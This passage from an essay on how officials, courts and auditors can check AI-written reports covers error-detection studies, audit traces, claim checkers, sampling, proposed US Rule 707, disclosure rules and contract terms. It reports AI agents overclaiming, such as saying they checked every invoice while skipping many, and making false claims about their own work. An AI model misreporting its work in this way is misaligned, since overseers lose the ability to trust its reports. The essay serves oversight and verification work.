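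At these rates, the ministry would benefit from running such a detector on every report an agent writes about its own work. The official could use the warnings to decide where to look, and most would be worth her time. She could conclude much less from an absence of warnings. If a report contains five false claims and the detector has an 87 per cent chance of catching each one independently, there is still about a 50 per cent chance that it will miss at least one.

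## Do recipients notice the errors, and what helps them?

When no detector catches a false claim, the official has to notice it herself. The clearest evidence on how often trained readers notice such errors comes from medicine, where researchers have given doctors AI output with known mistakes and counted how many the doctors corrected.

### Doctors who missed planted errors

Biro and colleagues (2025) gave primary care doctors AI-drafted replies to patients' messages, some with planted errors, and let them edit each draft before sending it. The study had only 20 participants, according to Coconote. The doctors sent 35 to 45 per cent of the faulty drafts unedited, and 13 to 15 participants failed to deal properly with each error, according to epocrates, a medical reference service. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that doctors missed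 two thirds of the faulty messages on average. This is close to the result of the experiment by Wen and colleagues, in which evaluators accepted up to 70 per cent of wrong answers.

Three quarters of the doctors nevertheless considered the drafts safe. They had the medical training to recognise the errors, and the messages were presumably much shorter than a ten-page review. The figures do not show whether doctors would have done better with drafts written by a colleague.

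Wrong advice can also lead people to abandon a judgement they would otherwise have got right. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale. Each image came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product, though the researchers had simulated the product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

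| Radiologists | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists misread more than half of the images when the suggestion was wrong. A real product might make fewer mistakes, so the figures do not predict results in a hospital. But a ministry could easily be in a similar position if it receives ten good AI reports and then a bad one.

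*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that correct AI advice made accurate decisions far more likely in a simulated diagnosis study with 223 health professionals, but wrong advice pushed accuracy below what they achieved without AI. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised study in which physicians followed a language model's diagnostic reasoning even when it was wrong.

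Some readers miss errors because they don't look for them. In a survey for *GhostCite* (2026), 23 of 30 reviewers of scientific papers said they do not check references thoroughly, and 24 had never suspected a fake one. The sample is small, but reviewers are supposed to look for faults. By contrast, 31 of the survey's 75 AI users said they often or very often came across invented citations in their own work.

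### Length, fluency and confidence

Readers may also trust an explanation more because it is long. Steyvers and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed people a language model's answers with explanations of different lengths. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. If a supplier expands the ministry's review from ten pages to thirty, the official may feel surer of it without being any better able to judge it.

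Steyvers and colleagues also varied how much doubt the explanations expressed. People were less confident in an answer when the explanation included "I am not sure" than when it included "I am somewhat sure", so readers do respond to stated doubt. The experiments used answers from GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, which are long out of date, but readers' reactions have probably changed less than the models have.

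*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), a comparison of tools for judging AI output, reports that explanations can make fact-checking quicker. But it also cites an experiment in which people were more likely to accept false claims when a language model supplied supporting evidence. An official who asks a chatbot to explain a doubtful sentence may therefore get a more convincing argument for the same error.

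People respond to human experts in a similar way. *The Message or the Messenger* (Gittings, Giffin and Salerno, 2025) reports three studies in which 1,853 mock jurors considered an expert's testimony about touch DNA, the genetic traces people leave on things they handle. The researchers varied the expert's education, gender and contact with the evidence. Only the jurors' satisfaction with the explanation consistently predicted how expert they thought the witness was. Jurors who thought the witness was more expert were more likely to reach verdicts that agreed with the testimony. A doctorate had no consistent effect on verdicts.

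These studies tested human experts, not AI, and some jurors may have found the explanation more satisfying because they were already inclined to convict. But if decision makers judge AI reports the same way, a fluent report could persuade them even though its author has no qualifications.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) analysed 18,978 conversations from experiments comparing AI with human persuaders. In the first study, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a person, and rated it again. AI shifted opinions 8.2 points further than members of the public did. It also shifted opinions 4.6 points further than 56 elite competitive debaters, even though the debaters had chosen the issues, researched them in advance and could win up to £1,000.

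AI's advantage seems to come from supplying a lot of information quickly. The debaters took about a minute and a half to write replies averaging 54 words, while AI replied almost at once with 294 words. When the researchers limited AI to similar speeds and lengths, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

The experiments tested conversations, so they do not show that AI writes more persuasive reports. A consultant with a month to write can also supply ten pages of information, which would remove much of the advantage that Hackenburg and colleagues found. The advantage could return if the official can question the AI system about its report and get a long, immediate answer to every objection. Knowing more about an issue offers a little protection. AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew less and 5.4 among those who knew more. People may also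 have changed their minds for good reasons, so a change of opinion does not mean that AI misled them.

### When readers distrust AI

Labelling text as AI-written makes people trust it less. *Artificial intelligence loses out to humans in credibility during corporate crisis responses* (Dolan, 2025) describes an experiment in which 447 journalism and communication students read a press release about chocolate bars that had made customers ill. Some saw it attributed to a spokesman called Chris Smith, and others saw the same text attributed to an AI system. On average, they rated its credibility at 4.82 out of 7 when it was attributed to Smith and 4.38 when it was attributed to AI. Whether the release apologised, expressed sympathy or just gave information made no significant difference.

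This is compatible with the evidence of over-reliance, because someone can be sceptical of AI in general and still accept its answer to a specific question. The students only had to say what they thought of a message, while the doctors had a task to finish and the AI offered them a ready answer. The radiologists also believed that the suggestions they received came from AI, and most of them still followed the wrong ones.

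*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify, and that non-specialists and junior staff agree with wrong output more often. Over-reliance is therefore the greater risk for an official with a deadline, no training in cardiology and a system that has been right so far. Readers are probably more likely to distrust a report than to over-rely on it when they have an easy alternative or have recently seen the system fail. Neither experiment tested both reactions on the same readers, so this explanation is a guess.

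A label also doesn't show the official which claims to doubt. If it makes her trust every sentence slightly less, she may reject a good report and still accept the one false figure in a bad one. And it works only if somebody discloses the use of AI. Deloitte did not do so in the version of the welfare review it first delivered to the Australian government.

### Giving reviewers the trace

Reviewers may do better if they can query the record of the work. In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) tested this with a research system that saves every step of its analysis. They took a paper about one of the system's projects, on predicting the effects of protein mutations, and used language models to insert 36 errors that misrepresented the code or the saved steps. They left out errors that were too obvious or almost impossible to find in the time available.

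Eight reviewers then had an hour each to find errors. Four received the paper and the code and could not use any AI tools. The other four also received the trace and an audit agent, an AI system that could search the trace and answer questions about it. These are the results:

| | Paper and code | Paper, code, trace and audit agent |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 4 | 4 |
| Average planted errors found | 0.25 | 3.50 |
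| Reported problems that matched a planted error | 1 of 21 | 14 of 33 |

Queen and colleagues describe this as a 14-fold improvement, but the first group found only one planted error. If it had found two, the improvement would have been sevenfold. With only four people in each group, one unusually good reviewer could also have made a large difference. Some of the other reported problems may have been real, because the paper may have contained errors that nobody planted.

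The experiment also does not show how much the trace and the AI assistant each contributed, because the second group had both and the first had neither. A group with the assistant but no trace would have helped to separate their effects. Even with both aids, reviewers found fewer than a tenth of the planted errors in the hour they had.

A second experiment, without human reviewers, gives better evidence for the value of the trace. Queen and colleagues took 50 claims from a report on another project, falsified 25 and asked an AI auditor to identify them. They scored the auditor with F1, which combines the share of false claims it finds with the share of its warnings that are correct:

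F1 = 2 × (share found × share correct) / (share found + share correct)

On a scale where a perfect auditor scores 1, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.965 with the trace and 0.268 with only the report. The auditor and the claims were the same both times, so the trace must account for the difference.

How the trace is organised matters too. The researchers repeated the test on a coding agent that kept its logs, code and results in one unstructured directory. One falsified report omitted a warning that the agent had used the same data to choose its model and to evaluate it. All three auditors missed the omission because the evidence was scattered across separate experiments. Before accepting a supplier's trace, the ministry could ask someone to find the source of one figure in the report. If that takes hours, the trace will be of little use to a reviewer.

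### What automated checkers catch

A claim checker compares each statement with a source and classifies it as supported or unsupported. Hobbs and Hinson tested their product, GauntletScore, on 29,320 claims that people had already labelled. It accepted 81.9 per cent of the supported claims and rejected 77.2 per cent of the unsupported ones. Its balanced accuracy, the average of these two rates, was 79.5 per cent. This was slightly above the best result on the public leaderboard, but the difference was too small to be meaningful. They finalised the system before the test and published its answers.

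Suppose three of the 60 claims in the ministry's review lack support. At these rates, the checker would catch two of the three on average and wrongly flag about ten of the other 57. The official would have 12 or 13 claims to look up instead of 60. But if the checker's mistakes are independent, the chance that it catches all three is 0.772³, or 46 per cent.

GauntletScore performed worse on the material most like a long report, which was multi-sentence summaries checked against full-length news articles. It caught 33 of 57 unsupported claims there, still the best score on the leaderboard for that material. It was most reliable when the first two of its three models both classified a claim as supported with high confidence. Those classifications were right 98.7 per cent of the time but covered only a fifth of the claims.

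Hobbs and Hinson point out that a false alarm takes up an expert's time and leads people to ignore the checker. If it takes 15 minutes to look up a claim and an hour of staff time costs 60 euros, ten false alarms cost the ministry 150 euros. A missed error could cost far more. If a report puts monitoring at 40 euros per patient per month and the true figure is 400, a scheme for 2,000 patients would cost 8.6 million euros a year more than expected. The ministry should therefore accept many false alarms about the cost of monitoring but very few about the spelling of authors' names.

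Other tools look for mistakes anywhere in a document. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system, GPT-5.5, found 71, while one commercial review tool found 30. All the systems together found 93. Running the same model again found no additional errors. GPT-5.5 cost about 30 cents a paper.

But GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers, and Litvak did not check whether the comments that matched no planted error were correct. An official with 50 comments on one document may need an expert to sort them. *To Err Is Human* (2025) measured false alarms for another checker, using published AI papers. People confirmed 263 of the checker's 316 warnings, or 83 per cent. In a separate test, the checker found 60 per cent of 90 planted mistakes.

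AI reviewers can differ widely in how many errors they find. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), the strongest systems found 57 to 73 per cent of subtle planted errors, while two open-weight reviewers found fewer than 5 per cent even of blatant ones. If a supplier tells the ministry that AI has checked a report, the ministry should ask which system was used and what share of planted errors it finds.

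The people who use these tools also need to keep checking. In *RefVerifier* (2026), eleven people who tried a citation checker said they would re-check a verdict of "not supported" and were wary of accepting "supported" without review. But a busy official may well stop checking after seeing 50 "supported" verdicts in a row.

### How many footnotes to check

An official without a claim checker can look up a random sample of footnotes. With ENISA's figures, 26 wrong footnotes out of 492, the chance of finding at least one wrong footnote in a sample of 20 is

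1 − (466/492 × 465/491 × … × 447/473) ≈ 0.67

The product is the chance that all 20 are right. Each fraction is the number of correct footnotes left divided by the total left, so the numerator and denominator both fall by one each time. The official would have to check 53 footnotes to have a 95 per cent chance of finding an error, which would take nearly nine hours at ten minutes each.

Short reports require checking a larger share of the references. If two of the 40 references in the ministry's review are wrong, she would have to check 31 for a 95 per cent chance of finding one, so she might as well check them all. Even finding no errors in 20 footnotes from a very long report gives 95 per cent confidence only that fewer than about 14 per cent of all its footnotes are wrong.

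Random sampling is a good way to test whether the author was careful, but a poor way to find a single mistake that would change the decision. Suppose a review makes 60 claims, its recommendation depends on five of them, and one of those five is false. A random sample of five claims has a one-in-twelve chance of including the false one, and a sample of 20 has a one-in-three chance. An official who instead checks the five claims that the recommendation depends on is certain to look at the false one.

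She can identify these claims by asking, for each claim in the report, whether the ministry would still fund the monitors if it were false. She should then check the figures against the trial's own tables, because an abstract may contain the same exaggeration as the report. A supplier who knows which claims she will check can take care over those and neglect the rest. Also checking a random sample of the other claims guards against this.

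### Finding what the report leaves out

Both methods start with what the report contains, so neither can find an omission. The invented summary of twelve trials left out the important fact that readmissions for other causes had risen. No footnote covered this fact, so no sample of footnotes, however large, would have included it. Checking the claim that readmissions for heart failure fell by 20 per cent would have confirmed it, though an official who read the rest of the trial's table might have noticed the other figures.

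Automated checkers have the same difficulty. Seven of Litvak's 100 planted errors were missed by every system, all of them deletions. In one paper, he had removed the statement that the authors had reported all their measures and exclusions. Without it, readers could not rule out that the authors had run many analyses and reported only the favourable ones, but no system flagged this possibility.

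Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested whether AI judges notice errors in AI-written notes of medical consultations. They made pairs of notes that differed by one fact, which they had removed, added or altered in one of the notes. A judging model read each note alongside the consultation transcript and scored it. Across eight ways of setting up the judge, it scored the faulty note lower in 79 to 94 per cent of pairs when a fact had been added or altered, but in only 50 to 63 per cent when a fact had been removed, where 50 per cent is the rate expected by chance.

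Changing the wording of the instructions or having the judge vote several times did not solve this. Having the model first list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note did help. The most sensitive version flagged 36.9 per cent of the notes with omissions and 6.2 per cent of the complete ones. This was a clear improvement, but it still missed nearly two thirds of the faulty notes. People may not share this weakness. Fox and colleagues mention a planted-error study in which physicians caught omissions about as often as factual errors.

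The ministry can use the same method, but it has no transcript from which to draw the list. A cardiologist could write one before anyone reads the review, so that the review's headings do not influence it. It might include readmissions from all causes, deaths, false alarms, how many patients stopped using the monitor, how long the trials lasted and whether nurses were on call at night. An official with no medical training could then check the review for each item. This check will catch only omissions that the cardiologist thought of, and it will not supply the missing information. If the review has no figure for readmissions from all causes, the official will have to get it from the supplier or the trials.

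## What do courts, audit regulators and public buyers require?

An official who finds a gap in the review can't always make the supplier fill it. Courts can refuse evidence and audit regulators can inspect a firm's files, but a ministry that buys a report has mainly the rights it wrote into the contract.

### The gap that Rule 707 would fill

Rule 702 requires American federal judges to check that expert testimony is reliable, but it covers only what witnesses say. If a professor testifies about heart monitors and relies on an AI agent's analysis, the judge examines the agent's method as part of the professor's. A junior consultant might instead bring the agent's report to court and testify only that he typed the question and printed the answer. Rule 702 does not clearly apply in that case, because he offers no expert opinion of his own.

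Whoever offers the report would still have to show that it is authentic, meaning that it came from that agent, though an authentic report can be completely wrong. Authenticity is much easier to show than reliability, because the judge only has to find that a jury could reasonably conclude the report is authentic. Under Rule 702, the judge has to find that the testimony is more likely than not reliable.

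The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), a group of judges and lawyers that drafts changes to the federal rules, proposed Rule 707 to close this gap. The version it published for comment covers "machine-generated evidence" that is offered without an expert and would fall under Rule 702 if it came from a witness. Courts could admit such evidence only if it met Rule 702's four conditions. The rule would exempt "the output of simple scientific instruments", such as thermometers and electronic scales.

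A draft note explains how judges should apply the rule. They should ask whether the system's training data represent the people in the case and whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances. If nobody can explain how the system reached its result, the judge should usually exclude the result, but the party offering it may overcome this objection with validation studies that show a low error rate. For the review of heart monitors, such studies could cover the references and figures but could hardly cover the recommendation, so a judge might well admit only part of the report.

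The committee's reporter, Fordham law professor Daniel Capra, gives *United States v. Gafford* (2025) as an example of the gap. A woman whose mail had gone missing posted an Apple AirTag, a small tracking device, to her own home and traced it to Gafford's address. Gafford objected that she could not explain how the device worked, but the appeals court accepted her account. Capra thinks the court could do so only under the lower standard for authenticity. The example is weaker than he suggests, because she had first posted the device to her brother and watched it arrive, which was a small test of the method. A consultant who had run an agent only once would not have even that much evidence of its accuracy.

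Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, writes that no evidence rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit (abstract quoted in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem*, 2026). He looks for a solution in hearsay law, which restricts second-hand statements. The committee thinks hearsay law is unsuitable because its remedy is to cross-examine the person who made the statement, and nobody can cross-examine a machine.

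### Is the rule redundant?

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules counted 59 comments on the proposal. Three supported it without conditions, 27 supported it with changes, and 27 opposed it. LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports that the American Bar Association also opposed the rule, calling it redundant.

The Department of Justice made the most detailed case that judges already have enough power. It cited the authenticity rules, as well as Rule 403, which lets judges exclude evidence that would unfairly prejudice or confuse the jury, and Rule 611(a), which lets them control how the parties present evidence.

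Capra replied that none of these rules deals with reliability. Under Rule 403, a judge weighs the risk of prejudice against the value of the evidence, and courts measure that value by assuming that the jury believes the evidence. An unreliable report that names the culprit would therefore count as very valuable. Capra had earlier found 25 kinds of action that judges had taken under Rule 611(a), and none involved excluding unreliable evidence.

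Some judges have dealt with AI evidence without a new rule. In *United States v. Gogic*, a drug trafficking case, prosecutors wanted to use spreadsheets of intercepted messages, and the defence said that AI had probably helped to create them. The judge refused to admit the spreadsheets unless prosecutors offered more evidence of their accuracy. The judge relied on the authenticity rules, and Capra concedes that the decision may have been wrong for that reason. A defendant shouldn't have to depend on a judge stretching those rules.

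A related objection is that the rule is premature. The Justice Department saw only "a handful of anecdotal cases", and the association of federal magistrate judges wanted to see what problems arise before writing a rule that might soon be out of date. Of the commenters who discussed timing, 24 wanted a rule now and 12 thought it was too early. Much of the disagreement seems to come from differences in experience. Some civil lawyers had never seen anyone offer AI evidence without an expert, while public defenders said that police witnesses were already presenting the output of systems they could not explain.

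### Is it too broad?

Most critics and some supporters disliked the term "machine-generated". One lawyer feared the rule would cover his own comment letter because he had written it on a computer. Others mentioned emails, dashboard cameras and fetal heart monitors.

Capra answered that the rule applies only if the same statement from a person would be expert testimony. Nobody needs expertise to report what a dashboard camera recorded. This answer is right about the rule's text, but the boundary is difficult to draw. A home monitor that displays a patient's blood pressure is taking a measurement. If its software adds that the patient will probably be in hospital within a month, it is making a prediction that would otherwise require a cardiologist. The New York City Bar Association therefore wanted the rule to cover only "inferential" evidence, in which a machine draws a conclusion.

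Commenters found the exemption for simple instruments vague. One law firm pointed out that the complexity of a device matters less than whether it measures or infers. Capra agreed to drop the exemption, because the output of a simple instrument such as a thermometer either is not expert testimony or is so plainly reliable that a judge can accept it without proof.

### Does it invite lawyers to dispense with experts?

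Several opponents thought the rule would make AI evidence easier to use. If it explains how to admit a machine's conclusions without an expert, lawyers may see this as permission to save the expert's fee. The National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers warned that the rule would encourage parties to remove experts from trials. The American Civil Liberties Union supported the rule but wanted it to require an expert, arguing that the police officer who operates a system can't explain it and that the documents describing it often come from the company that sells it.

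Andrea Roth, who had the original idea for the rule and whose article on machine testimony set out the problem, rejected this criticism. In a letter of 16 February, quoted in Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*, she wrote that "the status quo already allows" lawyers to offer a machine's conclusions without an expert. Rule 707 would add a test those conclusions must pass. She also expected little extra cost, because courts already hear the same arguments about software when an expert relies on it.

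Roth is right about the legal effect. But the opponents were partly worried about how busy lawyers and judges would read the rule, and only the note, not the rule's text, said that an expert would normally be necessary. Capra wrote that the committee hoped nobody would use Rule 707, because it was meant to send lawyers back to Rule 702.

Jonathan, Benjamin and Timothy Redgrave proposed a stricter solution that would ban AI output as expert testimony but let experts rely on AI if they could show it was reliable. Roth found three faults in their draft. It defined AI systems as unable to face cross-examination, although a chatbot can answer questions. Its ban was so broad that it might exclude a digital thermometer's reading. It also allowed AI output as "ordinary fact evidence", which could make most of the banned material admissible.

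Other commenters wanted separate standards for AI, because Rule 702 was written for people. The Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted prisoners, suggested asking whether the system's test data suit the case and whether anything went wrong in the particular run. These are good questions, but Capra showed that each fits under one of Rule 702's conditions. Separate standards might force a judge to exclude an agent's analysis when the professor relied on it but admit the same analysis when nobody did.

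### What the committee did in 2026

On 7 May 2026, the committee decided not to send the rule forward. Furman (2026), the judge who chairs the committee, explained in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* that the committee would study a revised draft instead. The new draft covers "artificial intelligence", which it defines as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people. It also drops the exemption for simple instruments and requires reasonable notice to the other side.

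The revised rule would also ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. In exceptional circumstances, the judge could accept other proof, such as unbiased validation tests. Committee members preferred this to a draft that always required an expert. Capra had also prepared a version that required the expert to testify at both the admissibility hearing and the trial, but he noted that it would have the same effect as Rule 702.

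This compromise addresses the fear that the rule would encourage lawyers to do without experts, but what would count as exceptional is less clear. One commenter said his own product could verify its output without a human expert, and Capra was wary of the claim because the man had a financial interest in it. An AI developer's own test results deserve the same suspicion unless outsiders can repeat the tests. At Roth's suggestion, the draft note published before the May meeting tells judges to consider whether independent evaluators have had access to the system.

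Overley (2026), in *Judiciary Panel Punts AI Rules, Mulls Judges' Survey Results*, called the May decision a dramatic delay. The committee then invited outside experts to a symposium. According to *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, a paper by Lawyers for Civil Justice (LCJ), the purpose was to find out whether the rule is necessary and, if so, how to make it workable.

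The symposium took place in Boston on 15 October. Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026), an article from an American law firm, reports that panellists struggled to separate AI-generated conclusions from "ordinary uses of software". The new wording had therefore not settled the dispute about breadth. Much of the discussion was about a separate proposal on deepfakes (realistic forgeries made with AI). In a survey of 931 judges, only 15 had reported that evidence was challenged as a deepfake, but that figure does not measure how often parties offer AI reports without an expert.

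The committee has not adopted Rule 707 or formally abandoned it, but Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. A separate committee was due to discuss on 21 October whether lawyers should have to certify their use of AI in court filings, and its agenda papers recommended against such a requirement.

For now, an expert who uses AI to prepare a report for a US federal court must satisfy Rule 702, and judges can exclude the report, as they did in *Kohls* and *LeDoux*. Courts have not settled how much of an expert's AI material the other side can see. Baker Botts says only a handful have decided whether prompts and related material can become part of the record.

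### Disclosure in England and Wales

The Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil court procedure in England and Wales, has proposed a disclosure rule for experts in *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents*, an interim report for consultation. The statement of truth that experts already have to sign would also have to name the AI tools they used and explain what they used them for. The rule would exempt "administrative uses", such as transcription, spelling and formatting.

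The council's working group originally had to consider only lawyers, but it asked for permission to cover experts too. It cites a 2025 survey by the training company Bond Solon in which 20 per cent of 525 expert witnesses said they had used AI in that role. The experts chose whether to take part, so the figure may not represent the whole profession.

The council treats other documents differently. Lawyers would not have to disclose AI use in written arguments they sign, because they already take professional responsibility for them. For trial statements by ordinary witnesses, the lawyer would have to declare that AI did not generate or rephrase the content, since the words should be the witness's own. Expert evidence may include AI-generated material, as long as the expert identifies and explains it.

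The proposal would give the ministry's opponents a useful start. If the professor disclosed that an agent had found the trials, the opponents could ask what the agent had searched for and which trials it had missed. The proposal would also reduce the unfairness the council mentions when one expert secretly uses AI and the other does not.

The council is inconsistent about how much experts should disclose. It doubts that they should necessarily have to disclose using AI for research or for extracting material from a large set of documents, but the proposed rule exempts only administrative uses and so seems to cover both. The proposed rule is better for literature reviews, because an AI agent that misses a trial during the research can change the conclusion even if it writes none of the report.

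The exemption for formatting is also risky. Claude introduced the error in *Concord v. Anthropic* while formatting a citation, and Deloitte blamed similar work for some of its errors in Australia. An expert could in good faith leave such uses out of the statement. The council could avoid this by stating that the exemption does not cover any tool that writes or rewrites a reference.

Some American judges already require more detail. The Civil Justice Council quotes an order by José Arteaga, a magistrate judge in Pennsylvania. Lawyers and people representing themselves who use generative AI for a filing must identify the tool and the passages it produced, and certify that they have verified every citation. Only the certification requires anyone to look at the references. Singapore does not require a statement in advance, but a court may ask for one.

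Disclosure will become harder as ordinary software includes more AI. The council worries that lawyers may struggle to tell when they have used AI, that long disclosure statements could cause arguments and delay, and that naming a well-known tool could seem to shift responsibility from the person to the tool. If nearly every expert report eventually carries the same sentence about AI, judges may stop noticing it.

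### Permission in New South Wales

The Supreme Court of New South Wales is stricter than the English proposal, which would let the professor use an agent and explain it afterwards. Under the court's practice note SC Gen 23, an expert needs permission (leave) before using generative AI to prepare the content of a report.

The note also has stricter rules for other documents. According to the Civil Justice Council, an affidavit or witness statement must include a declaration that AI did not generate its content. If AI helped with written submissions, the author must confirm in them that every citation exists, is accurate and is relevant.

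Asking first lets a judge discuss with both sides which system the expert will use and what records she will keep, while it is still possible to keep them. Ranson, the expert in *Weber*, could not recall his prompt when he was later asked about it. If he had applied for leave, he would probably have written it down.

Requiring permission causes delay, and perhaps a hearing, even for harmless uses. It also depends on experts' honesty as much as a disclosure rule does, because an expert who conceals her use of AI will not ask for permission. And a judge who gives permission has not checked the result. If the agent then omits the rise in readmissions for other causes, the court may trust the report more because it approved the method.

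Ontario is also drafting rules on AI-generated evidence and deepfakes. Wilbur (2026), in *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence*, reports that the province's Civil Rules Committee expected to have the text in November 2026.

### Auditors and their files

In the United Kingdom, the Financial Reporting Council regulates auditors. It published guidance on AI in March 2026, but an auditor's basic duties come from auditing standards that apply whatever tools the firm uses.

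One auditing standard requires records that let an experienced auditor with no connection to the audit see what the team did, what evidence it obtained and what it concluded. Another requires auditors who use the work of an outside expert, such as a property valuer, to consider the expert's competence and objectivity, and whether the work is good enough for the purpose. The auditor alone remains responsible for the audit opinion and can't transfer that responsibility to the expert or to an AI system.

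These duties fit the problem of overclaiming unusually well. Suppose an audit firm uses an agent to check 10,000 invoices for heart monitors. The agent skips 2,000 but reports that it checked them all, as many agents did in the file reviews by Smyth and colleagues. If 1 per cent of invoices are faulty and the agent catches every fault in those it reads, about 20 faulty invoices go undetected.

An auditor could test the agent by independently re-performing the work on a random sample of 100 invoices. The chance that the sample includes at least one of the 20 is

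1 − (1 − 20/10,000)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.18

or about 18 per cent. The sample would therefore probably reveal nothing wrong. If the firm has kept the trace, an ordinary program can compare the invoices the agent opened with the full list and find all 2,000 gaps. But the trace would not show whether the agent understood the invoices it did open, so the auditor needs both checks.

A ministry does not normally see an auditor's working files. It relies on the regulator to inspect some of them and penalise firms whose work is poor. Consultants who write policy reports usually have no such regulator, which is one reason the contract matters more when a ministry buys from them.

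### What a public buyer can put in the contract

Deloitte's undisclosed uses of AI in the Australian welfare review show why buyers need precise contract terms. Under a clause such as "the supplier may use approved AI tools", the parties could dispute whether approval for one task covers another, so the clause should name the task as well as the tool. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency publishes model AI clauses that federal departments can adapt for this purpose.

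In his comment on Rule 707, the lawyer Robert Thies lists what a party offering AI evidence should disclose. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules reproduces the list, which would also work well in a contract. The party would identify the system and its version, what it was used for, the data it received and any settings that matter. The party would also say who ran the system and when, what changes people made to the output, and which records the system keeps or deletes. If the health ministry asked for all this before work began, the supplier could not later say that the trace had expired.

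The risk of having to refund the ministry can give suppliers a financial reason to check their references. Suppose a supplier risks a refund of A$97,600, as Deloitte did in Australia, and could check 200 references at ten minutes each. At A$150 an hour, the check costs A$5,000. Leaving reputation aside, it saves the supplier money on average if it prevents a refund that was more than about 5 per cent likely.

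The threat of a refund gives suppliers a good reason to check for invented references, because readers find these fairly easily. It gives them much less reason to check for misleading emphasis. If the ministry has only a 2 per cent chance of discovering that the summary left out the other readmissions, the expected refund is less than A$2,000, and a full review of the summary by a second cardiologist could easily cost more. The ministry would do better to pay for that review itself.

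A refund clause must also define what triggers a refund. If the trigger is "material errors", a supplier could argue, as Deloitte did in both countries, that false references had not affected the findings. The ministry could instead make payment depend on a sample check of references and figures by someone the supplier did not choose. The contract could also require the supplier to pay for someone else to redo the analysis without any false items.

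### Which check catches which fault?

In the table, "yes" means that the check can reveal the fault if done well, and "partly" means that it reveals only some cases. "Indirectly" means that the check gives people a reason to be careful or look more closely, but somebody else still has to find the fault.

Exclusion and refunds are the clearest examples of indirect checks. The judge in *Kohls* could exclude Hancock's declaration only after its false citations were discovered, and Deloitte repaid money only after an academic noticed an unfamiliar book title. A reliability hearing is a more direct check, because the judge can ask how the expert reached a figure. But nobody at the hearing will notice that the report omits a relevant study unless they already know about that study.

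The last column lists the most relevant evidence. The experiments dealt mainly with false or unsupported statements, so they offer little support for any entry under misleading emphasis. The "Yes" for re-performance under misleading emphasis assumes that a specialist goes back to the trials and writes a separate summary, because checking the original summary sentence by sentence would not be enough.

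| Check | Fabricated citation | Unsupported claim | Overclaiming | Misleading emphasis | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of AI use | Indirectly | Indirectly | Indirectly | Indirectly | Dolan found that an AI label lowers trust, but did not test whether readers find more errors |
| Signature | Indirectly | Indirectly | Indirectly | Indirectly | Weak: Hancock signed false citations under penalty of perjury |
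| Exclusion | Indirectly | Indirectly | Indirectly | Indirectly | Court cases show that it removes faulty reports, not that it prevents them |
| Refund | Indirectly | Indirectly | Indirectly | Indirectly | One partial repayment, after outsiders had found the errors |
| Reliability hearing | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Individual cases, such as *Weber*, where the expert could not explain his use of Copilot |
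| Independent re-performance | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Good for references: people found Deloitte's invented sources by looking for them. Hobbs and Hinson's automated checker rejected 77% of unsupported claims |
| Access to the trace | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Good: with the trace, the detector by Yang and colleagues caught 87% of false or unsupported claims in work reports, and an AI auditor tested by Queen and colleagues did far better than with the report alone |
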